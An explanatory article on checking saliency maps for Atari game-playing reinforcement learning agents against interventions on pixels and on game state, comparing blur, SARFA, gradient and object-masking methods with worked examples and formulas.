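# Ground truth for saliency maps from interventions in reinforcement learning agents

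## Saliency maps for game-playing agents, and what an intervention is

A saliency map gives each pixel in a neural network's input image a number for how much it matters to the network's output. Researchers usually show these numbers as a colour overlay on the image. They first used saliency maps on image classifiers, to show which part of a photograph led to a label such as "robin". In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program called an agent learns to act by trial and reward, researchers use the maps to explain why a trained agent makes the moves it does.

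A bright patch over the ball in a saliency map suggests that the ball matters to the game-playing agent. This could be false, and the map alone can't settle the question. Checking it requires independent evidence about the agent, which an intervention can provide. In an intervention, someone deliberately changes something and measures the effect.

### An agent that plays from pixels

Most of this research uses games for the Atari 2600, an old home console. The games now run on an emulator, a program that imitates the console's hardware. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) described the basic design, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses nearly the same layout for its Atari example. The emulator draws a colour picture of 210 by 160 pixels sixty times a second. Mnih and colleagues turned each picture grey, shrank it, cropped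 it to an 84-by-84 square around the playing area, and gave the network a stack of the last four. As *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, the stack lets the network pick up movement, such as the direction of a ball, which a single picture doesn't show. The input is therefore 84 × 84 × 4, or 28,224 numbers. It does not include the game state, which is the set of variables the emulator uses to draw the picture, such as the ball's coordinates or the number of lives left.

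The agent learns a policy, which is a rule that turns its input into a probability for each action. Its reward at each step is the change in the score. Its return is the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with later ones discounted:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a point received a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point received now. The state value, $v^\pi(s)$, is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows policy π. The action value, $q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in $s$ and then follows π.

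In the agent that Mnih and colleagues built, the network outputs an estimated action value for every legal action (between 4 and 18, depending on the game), and the agent picks the action with the largest value, apart from some random moves for exploration. Other agents output the policy itself. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) examined agents of this kind in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. Each has a single network that outputs a raw score, or logit, for each action and one estimate of the state value. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities, $\pi(a) = e^{z_a} / \sum_b e^{z_b}$. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit changes none of them, which complicates the choice of what to measure.

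### How researchers make the maps and what they conclude from them

Gradient methods compute how fast an output would change for a tiny change in each pixel. Perturbation methods alter a patch of the picture, for instance by blurring it, and record how much the output changes. Object-based methods do the same with whole objects, which they find by template matching and then mask. Attention-based methods add a module to the network that weights regions of the picture, and display those weights. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews literature up to 2024 and lists 32 works on saliency maps for agents, of which 15 use attention, 10 use perturbation (including the object-based ones) and 7 use gradients.

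These maps look alike but measure different things. A perturbation map shows the result of actually changing the input, while a gradient map is an extrapolation from an infinitesimal change. An attention map displays a quantity from inside the network, with no change to the input, and does not by itself establish whether the output depends on that quantity in the way the colours suggest.

Greydanus and colleagues' study of an agent that plays Pong, a table-tennis game, is a good example of the conclusions people draw from saliency maps. The agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. After watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But in their saliency maps, hardly anything was bright except the agent's own paddle while the ball approached, and the ball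 itself stayed dark. They concluded that the agent was instead exploiting Pong's determinism by running through a precise series of moves, and that it had overfitted to this one opponent.

The ball may well hardly matter here, but the maps show this in only one sense, which is that blurring the ball in the current frame barely changes the logits. These agents also have a memory of earlier frames, which the blur left untouched, so they could still have got the ball's position from those frames. The maps don't show whether the agent would play as well with the ball hidden for a whole rally. Interpreting maps by eye is still normal practice. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), studies typically generate maps for one trained agent on a few frames and then inspect them visually.

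### Observing a variable and setting it

People with stained fingers get lung cancer more often, because smoking causes both the stains and the cancer. Scrubbing the fingers clean would not change the risk. *Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation* uses this case to explain a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which $P(Y \mid X = x)$ is the probability of $Y$ when $X$ happens to equal $x$, and $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$ is the probability of $Y$ when somebody sets $X$ to $x$. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) defines the operation as deleting the rule that normally determines $X$, setting $X$ to the constant $x$, and leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

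The same mistake is possible in Pong. Suppose a network responded only to the opponent's paddle. Because the opponent follows the ball, the agent's moves would track the ball closely over thousands of recorded frames, and anyone studying the recordings would think the ball was important. But painting the ball somewhere else, with the opponent's paddle left in place, would not change the agent's moves. More recordings would not help, because associations alone cannot support a causal claim, as Pearl (2009) explains in *Causal inference in statistics*.

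Interventions on game-playing agents can mostly be carried out directly, whereas in medicine the hard part is often estimating the effect of an intervention that nobody can carry out. Anyone who has the network and a suitable emulator can set a variable, rerun the same moment and measure the result. They still have to decide which variable to set, what value to give it and which result to measure.

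### The causal chain, and where to cut into it

One step of play runs as follows:

game state → picture → network output → action → next game state

The next game state produces the next picture, and the loop repeats until the game ends. The agent receives rewards along the way, and their discounted sum is the return. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019), which tests saliency maps by altering the game itself, represents the chain from game state to behaviour as a causal graph.

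Two convenient places to intervene are the picture and the game state. A pixel intervention changes the picture the agent receives but not the game state. If someone erases the ball from the picture, it keeps moving in the emulator, and the agent can still miss it. A state intervention changes a variable inside the game. The emulator then draws the picture from the changed state, so the two agree.

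Pixel and state interventions both have drawbacks. Atrey and colleagues object that pixel interventions produce pictures inconsistent with the way the game draws its screen. Such a picture may be off-distribution, unlike anything the network was trained on, and the network's output on it may mean little. State interventions avoid pictures the emulator cannot draw, but they can't isolate the effect of a single pixel. Moving the ball, for example, changes the screen both where the ball was and where it is now, and also changes how the game continues.

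We can measure an intervention's effect on the network's output, the action, or the return. Combining these three measurements with the two places to intervene gives six different questions about the same ball.

| | Measure the network's output | Measure the action | Measure the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Change the picture** | Do the logits or values move when the ball's pixels disappear? | Does the agent choose a different move? | Does the agent score less if it plays on without those pixels? |
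| **Change the game state** | Do the logits or values move when the ball is elsewhere and the emulator redraws the screen? | Does the agent choose a different move from the new position? | Does the rest of the game bring in more or fewer points? |

Changing the game state can affect the return both through the rules of the game and through the agent's input. In Pong, moving the ball out of reach makes even an agent that ignores the picture and presses buttons at random lose points. A large effect on the return can therefore show that the ball matters in Pong without showing that it influences this agent's choices. A change to the picture alone can affect the return only through the agent's actions.

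The output column also needs care, because a network's value estimate can change when the agent's return does not. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) separates an agent's behaviour (which action it takes) from outcomes (what the action leads to, such as the expected return) and predictions (estimates of those outcomes), and criticises earlier work for often conflating them. Under this division, the state-value output of a network like the one in the Pong example is a prediction. Blurring a patch can change that estimate a lot without affecting the agent's score, so a map of the value output is no substitute for measuring the return.

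### Oracles

An oracle is a procedure that measures the effect of a stated intervention on a stated quantity, and whose result serves as the right answer for a saliency map. Specifying one takes a choice of intervention, a choice of replacement and a choice of measured quantity. The replacement is whatever goes in where the removed thing was: black paint, blur, an average colour, a patch from another frame. (For a state intervention it is the new value of the variable, such as the ball's new position.) For a region $R$ of a picture $x$, a replacement $r$ and a measured quantity $m$, the effect is

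$$E(R) = m(x) - m(x_{R \leftarrow r}),$$

where $x_{R \leftarrow r}$ is the picture with $r$ put in place of $R$. When $m$ is a list of numbers, such as all the action values, one also has to say how to turn the list of differences into a single score.

These choices can reverse which object counts as more important. For example, a hypothetical network might assign action values of 2.0 to up, 1.9 to stay and 0.4 to down. Blurring the ball lowers all three values by 1.0, while blurring the paddle lowers only the value of up, by 0.15. An oracle that adds up the changes in the output gives the ball a score of 3.0 and the paddle 0.15. An oracle based on the chosen action gives the ball a score of zero, because up still has the highest value, but counts the paddle as decisive, because blurring it makes the agent stay put. If the oracle measures the return, and the blur lasts for a single decision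 in a deterministic game, the ball again scores zero, because the same action leads to the same game. Blurring the paddle lowers the return by about 0.1, if the network's original estimates were accurate, because the agent takes an action worth 1.9 instead of one worth 2.0. A map that colours the ball brightly and the paddle faintly agrees with the output oracle and contradicts the other two. Using black paint instead of blur might change all of these numbers.

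### Why image classifiers raise only part of the problem

Much of this also applies to image classifiers, since removing pixels from a photograph also requires choosing replacements and can produce off-distribution inputs. But *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts single predictions, such as a classifier's label, with an agent's sequential interaction with its environment, and this difference has considerable consequences for an oracle.

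An agent's action changes what it sees next. A small change to one frame can make the agent choose a different move, which changes the frames that follow, or the agent can recover within a few frames and lose nothing. The immediate effect on the agent's output does not show which will happen, and Mnih and colleagues point out that the reward for an action may arrive thousands of steps later. The experimenter must also choose how long an intervention lasts, which is not a choice with a single photograph. Someone who erases the ball, for example, can erase it from the newest frame of the stack, from all four frames, or for the rest of the game.

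The agent's moves also determine which pictures it sees. Mnih and colleagues note that when an agent's best action is to move left, its training data comes mostly from the left-hand side of the screen. A picture that the emulator draws faithfully can therefore still be off-distribution for an agent whose policy never led to it. State interventions reduce the problem of off-distribution inputs but don't eliminate it.

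Games do have one large advantage over photographs. In an emulator with editable variables, an experimenter can change the game state and render the frame again, whereas a photograph of a robin has no underlying game state to edit.

Researchers have given four answers to what an agent's saliency map should agree with. The first is how the network's output changes when the experimenter alters pixels. The second is how the agent responds when the experimenter changes the game itself and lets it redraw the picture. The third, which Beechey and colleagues use to explain outcomes, is how the expected return changes when the agent has to act without some of its information. The fourth is that only a system whose mechanism is known by construction can provide the truth. An example is an agent trained to depend on a planted cue, which is a feature that the experimenter put into the input. Researchers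 can combine these approaches, as Greydanus and colleagues did when they built their maps by blurring pixels and, in the same paper, trained agents on hints planted in the frame. Much of the apparent disagreement between authors is about which question they are asking.

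## First answer: a pixel matters if changing it changes the network's output

An Atari agent gets information about the game only through its input image, so the ball's position can affect the next move only through the pixel values. Anyone with a copy of the network can change those values and run it again. The trained network is a fixed function, so the same input always produces the same output. An experimenter can therefore measure a pixel's effect on the output to the precision of the computer's arithmetic.

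If an agent has a memory, its output also depends on what it has stored from earlier frames, so the experimenter has to restore the same memory before each run. Greydanus and colleagues also tested the memory by shrinking the stored numbers by 1%. In Pong and Breakout, this changed the policy most just before the ball reached the paddle. They call the result preliminary, since the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

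### The oracle as a formula

The general formula for an oracle used a single replacement. To allow for several, we take the output $m(x)$ on the original frame and subtract the average output with a set $S$ of pixels replaced:

$$E_m(S) = m(x) - \mathbb{E}_{r \sim D}\left[\,m(x_{S \leftarrow r})\,\right]$$

Here $D$ is the distribution from which the experimenter draws the replacements $r$. If the replacement is always the same, such as black paint, one run gives the exact answer. Otherwise the experimenter has to estimate the average over $D$ from samples. A positive result means the output is higher, on average, with the original pixels than with the replacements.

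Earlier work on image classifiers used similar formulas. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) gives an algorithm that replaces a patch with several samples, averages the classifier's output over them and compares the average with the original output. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017) reports that using more than ten samples made no significant difference, and that removing even single pixels noticeably affected the classifier.

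Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make the causal argument for this kind of oracle. They treat a model's inputs as the causes of its output. In Pearl's notation,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid do(X_T = x_T)\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,f(x_T, X_{\bar T})\,],$$

where $f$ is the model, $Y$ its output, $T$ the set of inputs that keep their original values and $\bar T$ the rest, which take values drawn at random from their usual joint distribution. With $S = \bar T$, this is the second term of the oracle formula. Computing it requires no knowledge of how balls and paddles influence each other in the game. The only causal fact it relies on is that the inputs cause the output.

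This also affects which values to average over when hiding an input. Janzing and colleagues give an example with two inputs, say the opponent's paddle and the ball in Pong. Each is 0 or 1, the two are always equal in play, and the output copies the paddle. Suppose someone hides the paddle and fills in its likely value given the ball. They will always fill in the right value, so the ball seems informative. If they then divide the credit by Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over every order of revealing the inputs, the ball gets a credit of 1/4 when both inputs are 1. If they draw the paddle's value without looking at the ball, the ball gets zero. Zero is correct, because this network ignores the ball. However, such draws produce combinations of ball and paddle that never occur in play.

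### Which output to measure

The oracle's answer depends on which of the network's outputs is measured. A hypothetical network has logits of 2, 1 and 0 for up, stay and down, and a separate estimate of the state value. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Replacing each of four patches has the following effects.

| Result of replacing the patch | Effect on the logit of up | Effect on the probability of up | Top-ranked action | Effect on the state value |
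|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A: all three logits fall by 1 | 1.0 | 0 | Still up | 0 |
| Patch B: the logit of stay rises by 1.2 | 0 | 0.24 | Changes to stay | 0 |
| Patch C: the logit of up falls by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.12 | Still up | 0 |
| Patch D: only the value estimate falls, by 0.8 | 0 | 0 | Still up | 0.8 |

Patch A matters most to the logit of up, though it doesn't affect what the agent does. Patch B matters most to the probability of up, even though it doesn't change up's logit, because the probability also depends on the logits of the other actions. Patch D matters only to the value estimate.

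Whether patch C matters to behaviour depends on how the agent chooses its action. Replacing C makes the agent go up less often if it samples from the action probabilities, but has no effect if it always takes the top-ranked action. An oracle based on the top-ranked action will also probably give most single pixels a score of zero, and it will score a pixel that almost changes the action the same as one the network ignores.

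Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out a further difficulty with networks that output action values. Each action value combines how good the current state is with how good that action is in it. If replacing a patch lowers all the action values equally, the network's estimate of the state's value falls, but its ranking of the actions stays the same. Huber and colleagues therefore test saliency maps by measuring both the action value, which they use to study the estimate of the state, and the advantage, which is the action value minus the state value. The advantage shows how much better an action is than the agent's usual play from that state.

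### What it costs to test every pixel

A forward pass, one run of an input through the network, returns all the logits or action values along with any value estimate, so measuring more outputs takes almost no extra computation. Testing each of the 84 × 84 × 4 input numbers one at a time takes 28,224 forward passes per frame, plus one for the original. Sampling ten replacements for each number raises the 28,224 to 282,240.

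Huber and colleagues' timings allow a rough estimate of how long this would take. On an Nvidia GTX TITAN X graphics card, a map took about 11 seconds when they blacked out one pixel at a time and about 22 seconds when they blurred it instead. These maps apparently covered 84 × 84 = 7,056 positions, with each position altered in all four frames of the stack together, so blacking out took about 1.55 milliseconds per position. At that speed, testing all 28,224 numbers separately would take about 44 seconds per frame with one replacement, or about seven minutes with ten. A recording of 1,000 frames would take about 12 hours with one replacement. This is slow for a video overlay but feasible for an oracle, which only has to run on a sample of frames.

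Single-pixel tests can miss pixels that matter only jointly, for instance when neighbouring pixels carry the same information. Testing combinations could find them, but there are about 398 million pairs of input numbers, which would take about a week per frame at the same speed. The number of possible subsets is $2^{28{,}224}$, which has 8,497 digits, so no computer could test them all.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes the usual solution, which is to choose a rule for summarising the subsets instead of listing them, such as removing features one at a time or computing the Shapley value. Exact Shapley values also take too much computation for pixels. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) points out that even a single ordering of the inputs takes as many forward passes as there are inputs, and there are far too many orderings to try them all.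 RISE, one of the methods Huber and colleagues tested, samples random masks that each cover many pixels, and scores a pixel by the average output over the masks that leave it visible. With 3,000 masks, a map took about five seconds. The result is an estimate, and it measures something different from single-pixel removal because each mask hides much of the picture.

### The blur method of Greydanus and colleagues

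Greydanus and colleagues test blurred patches instead of single pixels. Their agents receive one grey 80-by-80 frame at a time and rely on memory for anything earlier. To test location $(i, j)$ in the frame $I_t$, they first make a blurred copy of the whole frame, $A(I_t, \sigma_A)$, with a Gaussian blur of width $\sigma_A = 3$. They then make a mask $M(i,j)$, an image of the same size whose values are highest at $(i,j)$ and fall off in a bell curve with a variance of 25, or a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The mask determines how much of each picture goes into the altered frame:

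$$\Phi_p = I_p + M_p\,(A_p - I_p)$$

Here $\Phi_p$, $I_p$, $A_p$ and $M_p$ are the values at pixel $p$ of the altered frame, the original frame, the blurred copy and the mask. If the mask equals 1 at its centre, the pixel there comes entirely from the blurred copy. Five pixels away, about 61% of the value comes from that copy, and ten pixels away, about 14%, so the blur fades out without an edge. Greydanus and colleagues wanted to avoid the grey squares of earlier work because a square adds its own colours and edges, and might, for example, raise a classifier's confidence that the image shows an elephant. They describe the blur as making the agent less certain where things are.

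The next step is to run the network on the original frame and on the altered one, with all earlier frames unchanged, and compare the logits:

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \right\rVert^2$$

Here $\pi_u$ is the list of logits, $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames up to now, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the altered frame $\Phi$ as its last frame. The score is half the sum of the squared changes in the logits. A second map uses the state value in the same way:

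$$S_{V^\pi}(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert V^\pi(I_{1:t}) - V^\pi(I'_{1:t}) \right\rVert^2$$

They test every fifth pixel in each direction, for 16 × 16 = 256 locations per frame. They then enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the picture, usually showing the policy map in blue and the value map in red.

The policy and value maps often differ, so what seems to matter in a frame depends on which map one looks at. In Space Invaders, the policy map lit up over an alien when the agent began to aim at it, and the value map lit up over the target later, when the agent fired. In Breakout, where a good player digs a tunnel through the wall of bricks, the value map was almost dark before the agent began its tunnel. Twenty frames later it was bright at the far left of the wall, and it stayed bright for another 70 frames.

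The score is a version of the pixel oracle with three further choices. First, the blur covers a region about 10 pixels across, so brightness at a point is evidence about the surrounding region rather than that pixel. Second, squaring removes the sign and makes a change twice as large look four times as bright. Third, the score sums over the logits of all the actions. In the example above, patch A gets the highest score, 1.5, although it has no effect on the agent's behaviour. Patch B gets 0.72 and patch C gets 0.125. Greydanus and colleagues say they used logits because these gave sharper maps than probabilities did, but sharper maps don't establish that logits are the right quantity.

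### Object saliency

Iyer, Li and colleagues, in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, ask the same question about whole objects. After finding the objects by template matching, they paint over one of them in the background colour and compute

$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a),$$

where $Q$ is the network's estimated action value, $a$ is the action the agent chose, $s$ is the original frame and $s_o$ is the frame without the object. This score keeps its sign. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost would get a negative score if the network's value went up when the ghost disappeared from the picture. Iyer and colleagues put the cost at $2k$ forward passes for $k$ objects. In fact $k + 1$ are enough, because the original frame needs only one pass.

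Measuring whole objects makes the maps easier to read and takes much less computation. However, a network may respond to something that nobody made a template for, such as a corner of the wall, and the maps won't show it.

### SARFA: effects on the chosen action only

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) argues that both of these scores highlight things that have nothing to do with the chosen move. In its chess example, the program Stockfish moves a bishop to b6 and traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it makes White's position much worse and changes the values of all the moves, so the earlier methods mark it as important. Removing a certain black pawn raises the value of another bishop move and doesn't change the value of the chosen move, but the pawn is still bright in a map that adds up changes over all the actions.

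Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), is meant to exclude both pieces. It has two components. Specificity means that removing a feature should lower the value of the chosen action $\hat a$ relative to the other actions. To measure this, Puri and colleagues put the action values through a softmax and take the change in the chosen action's share:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a),$$

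where $s'$ is the state after the removal. If all the values fall by the same amount, $\Delta p$ is zero, which deals with White's queen.

Relevance means that the removal should not rearrange the other actions among themselves. For this they leave out $\hat a$, apply a softmax to the remaining actions before and after the removal, and compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. This is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when they are identical:

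$$D_{KL} = \sum_{a \neq \hat a} P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)}{P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}$$

So $K$ is 1 if the other actions keep their proportions and approaches 0 as they change more. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two components, which is low if either one is low:

$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

For Atari games, Puri and colleagues use the same trained agents and the same blur as Greydanus and colleagues. Any difference between the two kinds of map therefore comes from which output each method uses and how its formula summarises that output.

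We can apply the formula to the earlier example, using logits in place of action values. Patch A now scores 0, as it should, and patch C scores 0.21. But patch B scores 0.38, although replacing it only raises the logit for stay and leaves the logit for up unchanged, which is the same pattern as with the black pawn. The relevance component barely lowers B's score because $K$ falls only to 0.92. The penalty can be much heavier when a removal drastically rearranges the alternatives, but the formula does not guarantee that features like the pawn will score low.

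Reading the score as a measured effect has other problems. $\Delta p$ alone is a proper oracle because it is the change in one stated quantity, but its harmonic mean with $K$ isn't the change in anything, so a score of 0.38 has no meaning outside the map. The formula also needs a positive $\Delta p$, and Puri and colleagues' definition has no separate rule for a patch whose removal makes the chosen action more likely. Finally, the softmax depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward in a game by ten would multiply the true action values by ten, which would change the map but not the best moves.

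Huber and colleagues found independent support for one part of the criticism. They took agents that output action values, replaced the learned weights of the last layer with random ones, and drew the maps again. A map that depends on how the network scores actions should then look very different. Maps made with Greydanus and colleagues' formula changed relatively little. They changed far more when Huber and colleagues measured only the chosen action's value, but replacing blur with black paint made hardly any difference. Evidently, the original maps changed so little because the formula sums over all actions. This doesn't validate SARFA's own formula, because Huber and colleagues tested the chosen action's raw value instead.

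They also noticed that none of the SARFA maps they looked at highlighted the in-game score, while maps from all the other methods regularly did. The current score helps a network estimate how well the game is going but has little to do with which way to move next. Whether a map should highlight the score therefore depends on whether the map is meant to explain that estimate or the choice of move.

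### Gradients and finite changes

Gradient methods compute the slope of an output with respect to all 28,224 input numbers in one backward pass through the network, without replacing any pixels, so they take very little compute. Iyer and colleagues describe this as approximating the network near the current frame with a linear function, whose coefficients are the saliency map.

Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-input network to show how this can fail:

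$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

The output rises with $x$ until $x = 1$, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so a gradient map would mark this input as irrelevant, even though replacing 2 with 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. The unit is saturated, meaning that small changes to its input have no effect. Replacing 2 with 1.5 also leaves the output at 1, so a finite change reveals the dependence only if it brings $x$ below 1.

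A gradient can also overstate a pixel's effect. Let $g(x) = 10 \max(0,\, x - 0.9)$ and take the input $x = 1$. The slope there is 10, so a straight-line extrapolation predicts that setting $x$ to 0 will lower the output by 10. The output falls by only 1, because the function is flat below 0.9.

Both numbers are correct, because the two calculations measure different things. People who look at a saliency map usually want to know what would happen if the ball weren't there, and a gradient doesn't measure that. Greydanus and colleagues describe their blur score as approximating the squared slope in the direction of the blur. The approximation holds only where the network is close to linear over the whole step from the sharp patch to the blurred one.

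Sundararajan and colleagues' integrated gradients method adds up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual one. For the saturated unit with a baseline of 0, this gives 1, the same as the finite change. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) likewise justifies the method by noting that the plain gradient is measured only at the end of this line, where the output has already flattened. With several inputs, however, integrated gradients and single replacements can still disagree, even when both are calculated correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley values, also correctly calculated, give each input 1/2. The single-replacement oracle gives each input 1, because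 setting either one to 0 on its own lowers the output by 1.

### The objection that this is not about play

People usually look at a saliency map to learn how the agent plays. The pixel oracle measures how the network's output responds to altered input, which may be of little help. Erasing the score display can change the value estimate without changing any move. Blurring a patch can change a move that makes no difference to the game. Atrey and colleagues also object that the game might never produce the altered image, in which case the measurement is exact but concerns a situation the agent will never face.

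One can reply that a per-pixel map need not claim anything about how the agent plays. Janzing and colleagues restrict their causal statements to what they call "this technical input / output system" and exclude relations in the world outside the computer. If someone claims only that certain pixels affect a certain output under a certain replacement, the measured effect settles whether the claim is true, however strange the altered picture looks. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) draws a similar distinction for predictive models in general, arguing that no single way of averaging over missing features is always right and that the choice depends on whether one wants to explain the model or the data.

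This reply seems right as long as people keep to the narrow claim, but they often don't. Iyer and colleagues interpret a positive score as meaning that the object brings the agent future reward, but they measured only how the network's estimate changed after they painted over the object. Greydanus and colleagues concluded from a dark ball in Pong that the agent had overfitted to its opponent. That may be true, but it is a prediction about how the agent would do against a different opponent, and blurring pixels in recorded frames can't test it. Someone who only wants to know whether the network uses the score display in a given frame can paint over the display and compare the outputs, and they need no theory of the game to interpret the result.

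## Second answer: change the game and let it redraw the picture

Atrey and colleagues (ICLR 2020) think that altering pixels is a poor way to test claims about play, such as that the agent aims at a gap in a wall or keeps away from nearby enemies. Because gaps and enemies are part of the game, the researchers change the game itself and let it draw the new picture.

One of their reasons is the earlier objection that pixel edits produce pictures the game could never draw. The other is that concepts and pixels don't match up one to one. A tunnel in Breakout is a column of missing bricks, and its pixels have the same colour as the empty space under the wall. Blurring its edges changes the pixels, but it is unclear whether the picture still contains a tunnel. If the logits then change, the network has responded to the blur, but not necessarily to the tunnel.

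With a pixel oracle, the experimenter supplies the replacement. With a state oracle, the game does:

$$E_m(V) = m(F(g)) - \mathbb{E}_{v \sim D}\left[\,m(F(g_{V \leftarrow v}))\,\right]$$

Here $g$ is the game state, $F$ is the part of the game that turns $g$ into a picture, $V$ is a game variable, such as the ball's position, and $D$ is the distribution from which the experimenter samples new values $v$. If the agent sees four frames at once, the experimenter has to redraw all four, or the ball will seem to jump. The result is a single number for the whole variable and isn't divided among pixels.

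Instead of calculating this effect, Atrey and colleagues make saliency maps before and after changing the game and check whether the brightness changes as a claim predicts. This test is less direct, and much of the argument over their results is about the choice to use it.

### Three classes of intervention

Atrey and colleagues sort interventions by what they change.

| Class | Changes the pixels | Changes the game state | Changes the concept of interest | Example |
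|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Yes | No | No | Adding faint noise that fools the network |
| Semantics-preserving | Yes | Yes | No | Mirroring the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Moving the player to a new position |

In research on causal models, a "fat-hand" intervention is one meant to change one thing that also changes other relevant things, as if a clumsy hand had pressed several keys. Most saliency methods distort the picture, though masking whole objects may sometimes have one of the other effects.

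Whether an edit preserves the semantics depends on the concept in question. Sliding the Breakout wall sideways keeps the tunnel but changes its distance from the paddle. The same edit can therefore be a clean test of one claim and a fat-handed test of another, so researchers have to state the claim before they can classify the edit.

### What people claim from saliency maps

Atrey and colleagues went through 90 papers to find out how researchers use the maps, and found 46 claims about agents in 11 of them. In all 46, the writers took a bright area to be what the agent was focusing on. In 40, they also used it to explain the agent's behaviour. Only 3 of the claims came with any further experiment.

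In one of the three, researchers added a pellet beside the usual route of a Ms. Pac-Man agent. The agent kept to its route and left the pellet uneaten, which supported the idea that it had memorised its moves. In another, researchers turned a triangular formation of Space Invaders aliens upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. The third concerned Seaquest, in which the player commands a submarine. Researchers concluded from generated images that the agent had not learned to surface for oxygen, then watched more games and found that it mostly died of suffocation. The 43 claims without an experiment include Greydanus and colleagues' conclusion that their Pong agent had overfitted to its opponent.

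The survey has a narrow base, since 17 of the 46 claims come from a single paper and another 8 from Greydanus and colleagues. It still gives a fair idea of how easily researchers go from describing a map to theorizing about the agent. Some of these theories are also hard to test. One paper claimed that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and it isn't obvious what experiment could disprove this.

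Atrey and colleagues recommend stating every claim in the same form:

$$X \text{ is salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the agent has learned } R, \text{ resulting in } B$$

$X$ is a set of concepts, $R$ is a representation that the network computes from the pixels, and $B$ is a behaviour over many frames. In the Breakout example, $X$ is the bricks, $R$ identifies a partly complete tunnel, and $B$ is moving the paddle to hit the ball towards it. The template is useful mainly because it makes people commit to a $B$, which anyone can check by watching the agent. $R$ is harder to pin down, because several different representations could lead to the same brightness and the same behaviour.

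### ToyBox

Testing such claims requires a game that researchers can edit during play. Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018), in *ToyBox*, point out that the usual Atari emulator exports either a picture or the console's 1,024 bits of memory, without labels for objects such as bricks and enemies. Their ToyBox software reimplements three games, Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders. A researcher can pause the game at any frame, export its state, edit it and resume play from there (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019, *Toybox*). ToyBox runs Breakout at about 230,000 frames a second, compared with 52,000 for the emulator.

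The source code of the original games isn't public, so ToyBox can only approximate them. To check how closely it matches, Tosch and colleagues trained ten agents with each of three learning algorithms, on both ToyBox and the original games, and had each agent play thirty games. The scores were similar and the agents ranked in roughly the same order, except in Space Invaders, where the scores aren't comparable because ToyBox has only the first level.

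### The mirrored tunnel

Atrey and colleagues trained agents on Breakout and Amidar for 40 million steps with the A2C algorithm. For each altered state, they made three kinds of saliency map (gradient, blur and object masking) and measured how bright an object was on each map by averaging the values in a box around it.

Their first case study tests the claim that the agent aims at tunnels. In the original frame, a tunnel on one side of the wall was bright. They slid the wall sideways by various distances, and the tunnel dimmed when it moved left and brightened when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left. In other frames they mirrored the bricks alone, or the bricks, ball and paddle together. The brightness around the tunnel never carried over to the other side. They concluded that neither the tunnel nor its position relative to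 the ball and paddle accounted for the original brightness, which depended heavily on location.

This is a good reason to doubt that the agent aims at tunnels in general, but it doesn't show that the map was wrong. Atrey and colleagues assume that "learned policies should be semantically invariant" when someone manipulates the game, and that saliency should therefore be invariant too. Training doesn't guarantee this invariance. An agent that always digs in the same place rarely sees a tunnel anywhere else, and an ordinary image network isn't built to treat left and right alike.

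Suppose a gap in column 15 of Breakout's 18 columns raises a network's logit for moving right by 1, while a gap in column 4, its mirror image, has no effect. A correct saliency map is then bright over the gap in the original frame and dark over the gap in the mirrored frame.

An invariant map can also be worthless. A program that ignored the network and coloured every edge in the picture would pass the test, because it would colour the mirrored tunnel the same way as the original. Invariance is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a map to be correct.

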